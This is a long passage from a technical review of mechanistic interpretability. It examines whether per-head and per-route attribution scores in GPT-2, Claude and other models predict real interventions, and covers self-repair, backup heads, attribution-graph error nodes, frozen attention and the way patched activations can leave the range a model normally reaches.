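### The IOI circuit head by head

These averages come from 1,000 pairs of prompts, and all effects are changes in the logit difference. Adding up the scores of the heads in each class gives:

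| Class of head | Sum of PIEs | Sum of INTs | Sum of TIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 4.48 | −4.28 | 0.20 |
| Backup name mover | 1.07 | −0.62 | 0.45 |
| Negative name mover | −2.46 | 0.39 | −2.08 |
| S-inhibition | 0.56 | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| Induction | 0.03 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Duplicate-token | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Previous-token | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

These are sums of single-head scores, not the effects of patching a whole class of heads at once. Ignoring signs, the 26 interactions add up to 12.4 and the 26 PIEs to 9.5, so the interactions are larger in total than the effects they modify.

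L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) is a name mover. Its PIE of 2.575 is the highest in the model, but its INT is −2.281, so its TIE is 0.294. Splitting the interaction equally between this head and the rest of the model would give it 1.43. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second of the 144 heads by PIE but 142nd by TIE, so noising makes it look like one of the most harmful heads. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of ten IOI heads in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* and likewise found that L9H6 can make the prediction worse in one combination of heads and contribute in others.

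The name movers' interactions are probably negative partly because other heads oppose what the name movers write. The negative name mover L10H7 has a TIE of −1.25 in the intact model but +0.27 when all three name movers are noised. Noising a name mover therefore removes both its contribution and some of the opposition to it. In the denoising run, the name that the patch promotes is not in the prompt, so a head that works by attending to that name may have nothing to attend to.

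The heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. Induction head L5H5 has a PIE of 0.020 and a TIE of 1.082, and S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks 133rd by PIE but first by TIE. Their signal that "John" is a repeat doesn't help in a prompt about three other people. The 26 heads with the highest PIEs include only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, whereas the 26 with the highest TIEs include all nine. But the four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and only between 15th and 128th by TIE.

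Using the counterfactual with swapped names removes most of this disagreement. However, both prompts then contain a repeated name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads drop out of the top 26 by TIE. The two scores can therefore agree closely because the chosen prompts don't vary the mechanism of interest.

Even when the type of counterfactual is fixed, the PIE varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

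### Knocking out sets of heads

Noising all 26 heads in the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Noising all 144 heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Noising the other 118 heads alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. If the effects of noising the two groups were additive, noising both would lower it by 6.19. The cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52, which brings the total down to the measured value, apart from rounding. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but they push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is noised, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

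A linear model could produce the same numbers, so they are not enough to show nonlinearity. Suppose the outside heads pass on 2.52 units of signal from the circuit and add −1.08 of their own. Noising them in the clean run then lowers the output by 1.44, while noising them once the circuit has been noised raises it by 1.08. The cross-interaction between groups that feed each other therefore includes the effect of routes through both groups as well as any nonlinearity.

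The same caution applies to pairs of heads. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, the largest being −0.503. Vaidyanathan and colleagues read this as serial dependency, but a linear chain would also produce negative interactions, so they don't show that route scores fail to add up. The gap between PIE and TIE is better evidence of such a failure, because it is zero in any linear model.

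### Self-repair

Removing a component often does less damage than its contribution to the output suggests, because later components partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when the layer was removed. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. Without self-repair, it should be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

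They found that a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and that late MLPs that normally push the top answer down did so less strongly. At the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The developers trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused GPT-2's backup heads.

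Self-repair can occur without an interaction. Suppose B = −½A and Y = A + B, with A going from 0 to 1. A contributes 1 directly, but removing it lowers Y by only ½, because B's contribution of −½ disappears too. This model is linear, so A's PIE and TIE are both ½, and the scores of its two routes, 1 and −½, sum exactly to ½. A backup that does nothing until A fails is nonlinear, and route scores measured in the intact model don't capture its effect.

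*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most self-repair is of the first kind. It studies how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their values for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons or similar directions contributed to the verdict:

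contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. For 68 of the 81 directions, γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights because they oppose the signal even when nothing has gone wrong. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

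But the statements in each pair differed only in the asserted attribute, so this result and the near-additive effects that Vig and colleagues found may not hold for prompts that differ more. The responses levelled off beyond −1.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and treat backups as dormant until something fails. On their IOI prompts, removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would predict. Their method, CoAx, finds backups in three steps:

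1. Measure how much the output changes when each head is removed from the intact model.
2. Remove a known set of heads, here the name movers, and measure every other head's effect again.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

In the saturating example, noising A first raises the effect of noising B from 0 to 1, so B would rank highly. In the product example, it lowers B's effect from 3 to 1. The change in each head's effect includes its interactions of every order with the removed set, so testing all the combinations is unnecessary.

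CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, CoAx's figure fell to about 40%. The test favours CoAx to some extent, because Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. In a more independent test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their clean outputs. Performance fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

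The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across twelve other tests on GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between CoAx's scores and measured repair was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads CoAx selected completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the model's next-best induction heads in only five of the eight.

The measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues help to reconcile the two accounts. Noising the name movers raises the total TIE of the eight backup heads by 1.06. More than half of this increase comes from L11H2, whose TIE goes from −0.36 to +0.24. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly change. Much of the backup on this task therefore comes from a head that lowered the model's preference for the right answer before the noising.

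Some searches for backups have found little. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for telling living things from objects in four models. Removing each circuit from the graph and searching again turned up no compact replacement. But the search used gradients, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that gradients can miss self-repair inside an attention head. If several positions hold nearly the same information, shifting a little attention from one to another changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even if the information matters.

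### How common each kind of gate is

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen and colleagues classify connections as AND, OR or ADDER gates, which might indicate how much of a circuit's work involves interactions. They applied this classification to the IOI task in GPT-2 small and checked it by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more than removing one.

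OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than either. This seems to favour the view that effects mostly add up but doesn't establish it, because an ADDER can still contain a large interaction, as the product example showed. The proportions also depend on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while a method that trains a mask over the edges found far more ADDERs.

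OR gates also make circuits hard to reproduce. A search that uses only noising needs to keep just one edge of each OR gate, and which one it keeps can depend on chance. With the mask method and circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of runs on IOI differed by about 90 more edges on average when the search used only noising than when it used both noising and denoising.

Interactions can also be modest. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares joint and separate removal of attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the others, the difference was at most 0.36, too small to interpret without repeating the experiment.

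### Why compiled test models mislead

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

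Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that also changes between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained models don't separate variables this way, so a method that confuses TIE with PIE can get a perfect score on most of these programs and still fail on GPT-2.

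*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast with broader tests. Hard-coded circuits met its criteria for an ideal circuit, while circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### Learned features

Most of these measurements concern attention heads, but attribution graphs use learned features, which might interact less. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* on six tasks, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them, and recorded the output. They fitted a model in which each feature adds a fixed amount, and tested it on new subsets.

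The additive model's predicted ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model left about 2% of the variation unexplained. When Ma and colleagues rotated the features into arbitrary directions within the same space, the unexplained share rose to 12%, so the learned features seem to interact less than arbitrary directions.

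PIE and TIE can differ even when an additive model fits well. In the product example, the four subsets of A and B give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 4. The best additive model assigns each component an effect of 2, leaves only 11% of the variation unexplained, and ranks the subsets correctly. Yet A's PIE is 1 and its TIE is 3. The additive model hides this difference because it averages each component's effect over the states of the other, much as the Shapley value does.

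Features can also interact strongly when researchers use them to steer a model. Ma and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs of directions reduced this to 39%.

### When a single score is safe

On prompts like the subject-verb pairs, where both directions of patching rank the heads almost identically, one score per head is enough for ranking. For other prompts, a researcher can check by patching in both directions. Similarly, one score is enough for a route if switching it on from the counterfactual run and switching it off from the clean run give about the same result. A researcher can also switch off all the published routes together to see whether their scores add up. Without such checks, the error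 can be large, as with L9H9, whose two scores differ by a factor of nearly nine.

None of these studies scored whole routes in both directions, so we don't yet know how much routes interact in a trained model. Ma and colleagues only removed features, so it would also help to measure the PIE and TIE of learned features by patching in values from a counterfactual prompt.

Evidence is also lacking for larger models, because the most detailed results come from GPT-2, which may not be typical. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of the seven model families they studied, even in intact models. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions. The correction is roughly proportional to the previous layer's output, so other models may contain many routes that cancel without necessarily having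 stronger interactions. Researchers could test this by scoring a few hundred routes from published attribution graphs in both directions, in a frontier model and on the graphs' original prompts.

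## Whether a linearised graph predicts interventions on the real model

The route scores in an attribution graph add up exactly to the output of a model whose attention patterns, normalisation factors and gates stay fixed. Only experiments can show whether the scores also predict the effects of interventions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away. The predictions can fail because the transcoders respond to an intervention differently from the MLPs they replace, or because the intervention alters something the graph holds fixed.

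### What the error nodes leave unexplained

Without the prompt-specific corrections, the transcoders' top prediction matches the original model's on only half the test prompts. An error at any layer can change the prediction, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the whole graph is wrong.

Adding the corrections back makes the outputs match the real model's, but it puts the unexplained part into error nodes. On the "telephone" prompt, 39% of the influence ended at these nodes even with cross-layer transcoders. This is a share of unsigned influence, so it doesn't measure how much of the logit the error nodes supplied.

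Mazur and colleagues report signed shares for their image generator, which processes the image and the text prompt in separate streams. Each graph explains one feature's pre-activation, apart from a constant. For image-stream features, other features supplied 46% of this value on average and error nodes supplied 30%. For text-stream features, the figures were 84% and 3.5%.

Error nodes can also hide a mechanism completely. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware, Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features, because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

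Newer transcoders reduce the problem slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a fixed number of active features among the layers instead of giving each layer its own limit. With 360 active features per token, this raised the share of influence that avoids error nodes by 0.04. But a graph can account for more of the activations on a prompt without predicting interventions any better.

### The tests in Circuit Tracing

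To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation and observe the effect on the original model. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change they would add at layer 3. To avoid counting that part twice, they use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs once, and hold them at those values throughout the range. The model's MLPs respond normally only after the last layer of the range.

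In one test, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the relative change in each downstream feature. They patched from the removed feature's layer to two layers above it. The size of the change had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence score between the two features.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change to the frozen and original models at one token, then compared the resulting changes in activations layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the real change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer comes from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

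The errors compound over later layers, which is a problem for route scores because a route from a word to the output crosses every layer. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, while the predicted size can become catastrophically wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the frozen model doesn't recompute its normalisation factors. Agreement was also slightly worse for larger dictionaries of features, even though these reconstruct activations better.

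In this test the frozen model could activate features that had been off. Route products are more restrictive because they hold every gate fixed, so those features stay off.

### What these tests can refute

In these intervention tests, Ameisen and colleagues also froze the original model's attention patterns. The tests therefore can't reveal errors caused by the graph's assumption that these patterns stay fixed. The toy product example illustrates this if B again acts as the attention pattern in the term 2AB.

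| Change to the clean run | Fall in Y predicted by the frozen model | Real fall, attention frozen | Real fall, attention free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product example: remove B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Saturating example: remove A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating example: set A to −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturating example: remove A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is the worrying one because the graph gives B a score of 1 and the test with frozen attention confirms it, but removing B from the model as it normally runs lowers the output by 3.

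The last row shows an error that the test can detect, because attention isn't involved and Q's gate can close. But if the patched range includes the layer containing P and Q, both keep their clean values and Y doesn't fall, so the test would wrongly confirm the graph's prediction.

The third row matters because the case studies usually set features to the negative of their value rather than to zero. In the saturating example, setting A to −1 cancels B's contribution and brings the output to 0, even though removing A has no effect. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the model needed the feature. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need steering this strong to change the prediction, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism. In the acronym example, steering the feature for an A in the second place at −1 had little effect on the output, while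 steering it at −5 had a clear effect.

For the case studies, they also tried several patched ranges and used the one with the largest effect. This makes sense when looking for any evidence of a mechanism, but it can't test a predicted effect size. The correlation of 0.72 doesn't test the sign of an effect, since both the influence scores and the measured changes are unsigned.

With attention frozen, a feature acts on the next one through fixed weights, so steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm a direct arrow in the graph, in Ameisen and colleagues' words. The downstream effects are more informative. If A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A will almost certainly suppress B, and the experiment tests whether C and the word also respond.

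The tests can still refute a wrong account of these later steps. The graph for 36 + 59 has separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the other mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 could come from adding 9 + 9, but by the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91. The experiments supported the separation of the routes but not a precise account of what the last-digit route computes.

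*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also supports the tests by pointing out that researchers change the transcoder's features but measure the effect in the original model's output. A transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the checks in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) change features in the replacement model itself, with attention frozen, so they can't detect a difference between the transcoders and the MLPs.

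### Later tests

Mazur and colleagues removed features from the original image generator and let the rest of the model, including attention, respond. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, removed each one at a single position, and measured the change in the others' pre-activations, which gave 870 ordered pairs per graph. They compared the size of each change with the total influence along all paths from one feature to the other.

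The average rank correlation between predicted influence and real effect was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The median for image features was 0.69 in the first image generator, and 0.64 and 0.57 in two others. These figures are respectable for a test that lets attention change, and close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found with attention frozen, though the models and procedures differ. But pairs with similar predicted influence could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more, so the graphs are much better at identifying strong connections than at estimating how strong a given connection is. The 86 targets also came from the paper's case studies, so they may not be typical.

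Error nodes accounted for much less of the text graphs than of the image graphs, but the text graphs' predictions ranked the effects less accurately. A small contribution from error nodes therefore does not guarantee that a graph predicts interventions.

For language models, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested the transcoders directly by comparing each one's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) with that of the MLP it replaces. A transcoder can give the right output on a prompt and still have the wrong derivatives, so that it responds wrongly even to a small change. The test does not involve attention.

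The match came mostly from what the researchers call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder both line up with a single MLP neuron. The other features didn't match the MLP's Jacobian and varied more between training runs with different random starts. Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, with one exception, but at most a third in early layers. Many of the arrows near the start of a route therefore pass through features that don't respond to changes as the real MLP does.

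Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from each MLP's most active neurons, followed by a trained linear map. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn in order to reduce reconstruction error apparently doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Cross-layer transcoders can also get the order of steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that produces the same behaviour. A researcher relying on the resulting graph would expect the output to stay the same after removing an intermediate step, but in the real model it would change.

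### Bringing attention back into the graph

Better transcoders wouldn't explain why a head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues address this gap by explaining each head's attention scores, which the head converts into its attention pattern. A score depends on the stream at the attending position, x_q, and at the attended position, x_k:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W is a fixed matrix for each head. Suppose sparse autoencoders rewrite the two streams as sums of features, with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ at the first position, and bⱼ and vⱼ at the second. Multiplying out gives

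score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term belongs to a pair of features and has the same form as 2AB in the product example. If either feature is absent, the whole term disappears. Anyone explaining attention therefore has to choose again between reporting interactions separately and dividing them between the features.

Pairs of features contain information that a list of single features would lose. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" at the attending position interact with features for a word that follows "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other across the two positions. Features from one pairing interact only weakly with features from the other.

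The number of terms is a problem, though, because with 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces a related problem by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Explaining 90% of an arrow in the attribution graph then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

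Kamath and colleagues also have to work out which heads carry each arrow. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. To avoid this, they put sparse-autoencoder features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one attention layer and they can list every head's contribution. The drawback is that attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, which makes them more specific to the prompt.

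Explaining the scores doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because each position's share of attention also depends on the scores at the other positions. If a head attends to two positions with equal scores, raising one score by 1 increases that position's share from 50% to 73%. If that score is already 5 higher than the other, the same increase raises the share from 99.3% to 99.8%. The effect of a pair therefore depends on the scores at all the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find which of them matter.

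Their interventions do let attention change. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they chose 3–10% of the model's heads and removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" position, but only where those heads calculate their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally". If so, tests with frozen attention can overstate the effect an intervention would have in normal use.

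### Integrating over steering strength

Another approach still uses derivatives but takes them at more than one point. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether language models can detect an artificial change to their own activations. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They find "gate" features that promote the answer "No". These features are most active when nothing has been injected and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted.

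Plotted against the strength of the injection, a gate's activation forms an upside-down V. The slope at any one strength says little about the whole curve. The researchers therefore calculate the weight of an edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature v as

weight = (1/ΔL) ∫₀ˢ (∂L/∂v) (∂v/∂u) (∂u/∂s) ds

where s is the strength of the injection, L is the output measure, and ΔL is the total change in L. The three derivatives follow the effect from the injection to u, from u to v, and from v to the output. Multiplying them at each strength before integrating is the same rule that divides an integrated gradient by route.

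The weight is an integrated gradient, so it measures how the output changed as the injection grew. It doesn't necessarily predict the effect of removing a single feature afterwards.

To test the paper's account, the researchers ranked gates by their direct linear contribution to "No" over "Yes". Returning the highest-ranked gates, up to 200 of them, to their values without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same to the 200 features that contributed most to "Yes" hardly changed detection. A large linear contribution therefore predicted a large effect on detection only for the features that favoured "No".

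### Hypotheses and predictions

Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to generate hypotheses about particular mechanisms, which they then test. They don't claim that the graphs predict every intervention, and they call their validation "very coarse". Ideally, they write, one could predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer on any other feature. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the graphs as sources of circuit hypotheses for interventions to confirm or refine.

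This is a good defence of the case studies, but it doesn't justify reading a route score as the size of an effect. Attribution graphs should also be compared with ways of generating hypotheses that take less computation. Mazur and colleagues made one such comparison, using prompts like "a white stop sign", for which the image generator tends to draw the usual red. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied how they chose the three. Features from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82% of images, and features that tended to be active at the same time as the red feature gave it in 77%, which is not a significant difference, but the graph's features destroyed the object less often (in 14% of images against 22%). The graph did help to choose features, but we can learn little about its scores from this test, because the researchers multiplied the features'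 activations by −80, far outside the range where a linear approximation could hold.

To test the scores themselves, researchers would have to record predictions in advance, which could be the signed scores of many routes in published graphs, including long routes and routes with scores near zero. They could then change only what travels along each route in the original model, by the same proportion every time and with any patched range fixed beforehand. They could run each test twice, with attention frozen and then free. Failures in the frozen run would point mainly to the transcoders, gates or normalisation, and the difference between the runs would measure what freezing attention leaves out.

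If the signed scores predicted the results when attention was free to change, they would be good estimates of real effects for changes of that size. If they predicted only the results with attention frozen, they would hold only for a fixed pattern of attention. The ablations by Mazur and colleagues come closest to this test, but they compare unsigned influence with the size of a change, so a feature that lowered another when the graph predicted an increase would still have counted as a success.

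## What must be fixed before a route has an effect, and how to report it

Even a graph whose scores predicted every intervention correctly would describe only particular components on particular prompts. A researcher who chose different components or prompts could find different routes in the same model. This raises the question of whether there is any fact about what a route does that doesn't depend on these choices.

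### The components

A route through learned features depends on the dictionary of features the researcher trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", so no graph built from the smallest dictionary could include a route through that feature. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally made its reconstructions more accurate, so these features contained information the dictionary had lacked.

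Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts that smaller ones keep separate. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for blue things and another for squares, while a large one has a single feature for blue squares. Both descriptions are correct, but if the two separate features are A and B in the product example, the large dictionary hides their interaction by merging them into one component.

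The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their features. Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of features between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, so the overlap may be smaller for larger models or larger dictionaries.

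Attention heads and neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the model itself, but using them is still a choice. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online forum post, points out that the usual causal framework requires researchers to pick the variables first, although nobody knows which units of a language model are meaningful.

### The counterfactual input

In the product example, both A and B are 0 on the counterfactual input. If the counterfactual instead sets A to 0 but leaves B at 1, denoising and noising A both give 3, with no interaction, and B scores 0. The two directions of patching agree because B never changes, much as they agreed on the IOI prompts that only swapped the names. A researcher who tried only this input would conclude that A's effect doesn't depend on anything else.

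The size of the change also affects which components a search finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) made counterfactuals for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The circuits they found changed as they varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. They regard each strength as defining a different question, since different components may transmit small and large changes.

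Most published scores are averages over many pairs of prompts, which can hide a lot of variation. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean when they measured effects exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they estimated them from gradients. An average can also combine effects with opposite signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol caused infection in younger people but prevented it in older adults. The average effect over all ages could be close to zero and describe neither group.

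### Values that no prompt produces

Patching can put a model into a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. We take the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second neuron's value from (0, 1). Both points are in the disc, but the patched point, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for any shape except a box lined up with the axes, patching neurons separately will eventually leave the normal region. They also found abnormal activations with three common intervention methods, including replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions.

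An abnormal activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It can be misleading if it switches on a neuron that is normally off. In another of their examples, a network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its neurons computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A give h = (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron is off for all four. To make the network answer A on a class B input, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (½, ½, 0, −½). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (½, ½, 1, −½), and the neuron's value rises to ½. The network then answers A, but only because of a neuron that no normal input activates.

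A patch can also seem harmless in one context but change the answer in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, to this network, it classified the same patched input as A if the signal was below 0.75 and as C if it was above. Without the patch, the signal had to reach 1 to produce C.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a related problem an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. For an input u, the hidden units are (u, 0, u), and the output is

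y = 2h₂ + h₃

The whole signal travels through h₃. The first unit, h₁, has no connection to the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The patch splits the difference in h₁ equally between the two units, so the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what we would get by patching h₃, even though h₃ hasn't changed.

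Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a GPT-2 small MLP that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They trained a direction in its hidden activations to control which of the two names in an IOI sentence the model treats as coming first. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 47%, but patching all the MLP's hidden activations increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. In the same test on a direction in the residual stream, the reduction only fell from 141% to 128%. A reduction over 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

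Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test rejects even h₃ in the toy network. When they remove the part of h₃'s direction that doesn't affect the output, patching moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they use the shortened vector left after the removal. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output reaches 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because the network has only one output. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to be useful, whereas the MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs.

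Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that we can rotate the axes of the toy network's hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Which direction carries the signal in the toy network therefore depends on the choice of variables. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which is a good reason to keep the usual variables there.

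Whether an abnormal state is a problem depends on the claim. The misleading direction works for someone who only wants to control the output, but it is poor evidence about the route the model takes on ordinary prompts. Patching the entire output of a head or an MLP avoids the problem with directions, but the components that read it still receive a mix of messages from two prompts. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far patched activations are from normal ones and to repeat the intervention in other contexts. They also developed a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to normal, but warn that it doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays off.

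### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Researchers often support a circuit by showing that it reproduces the model's behaviour, but more than one circuit can pass this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, and could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

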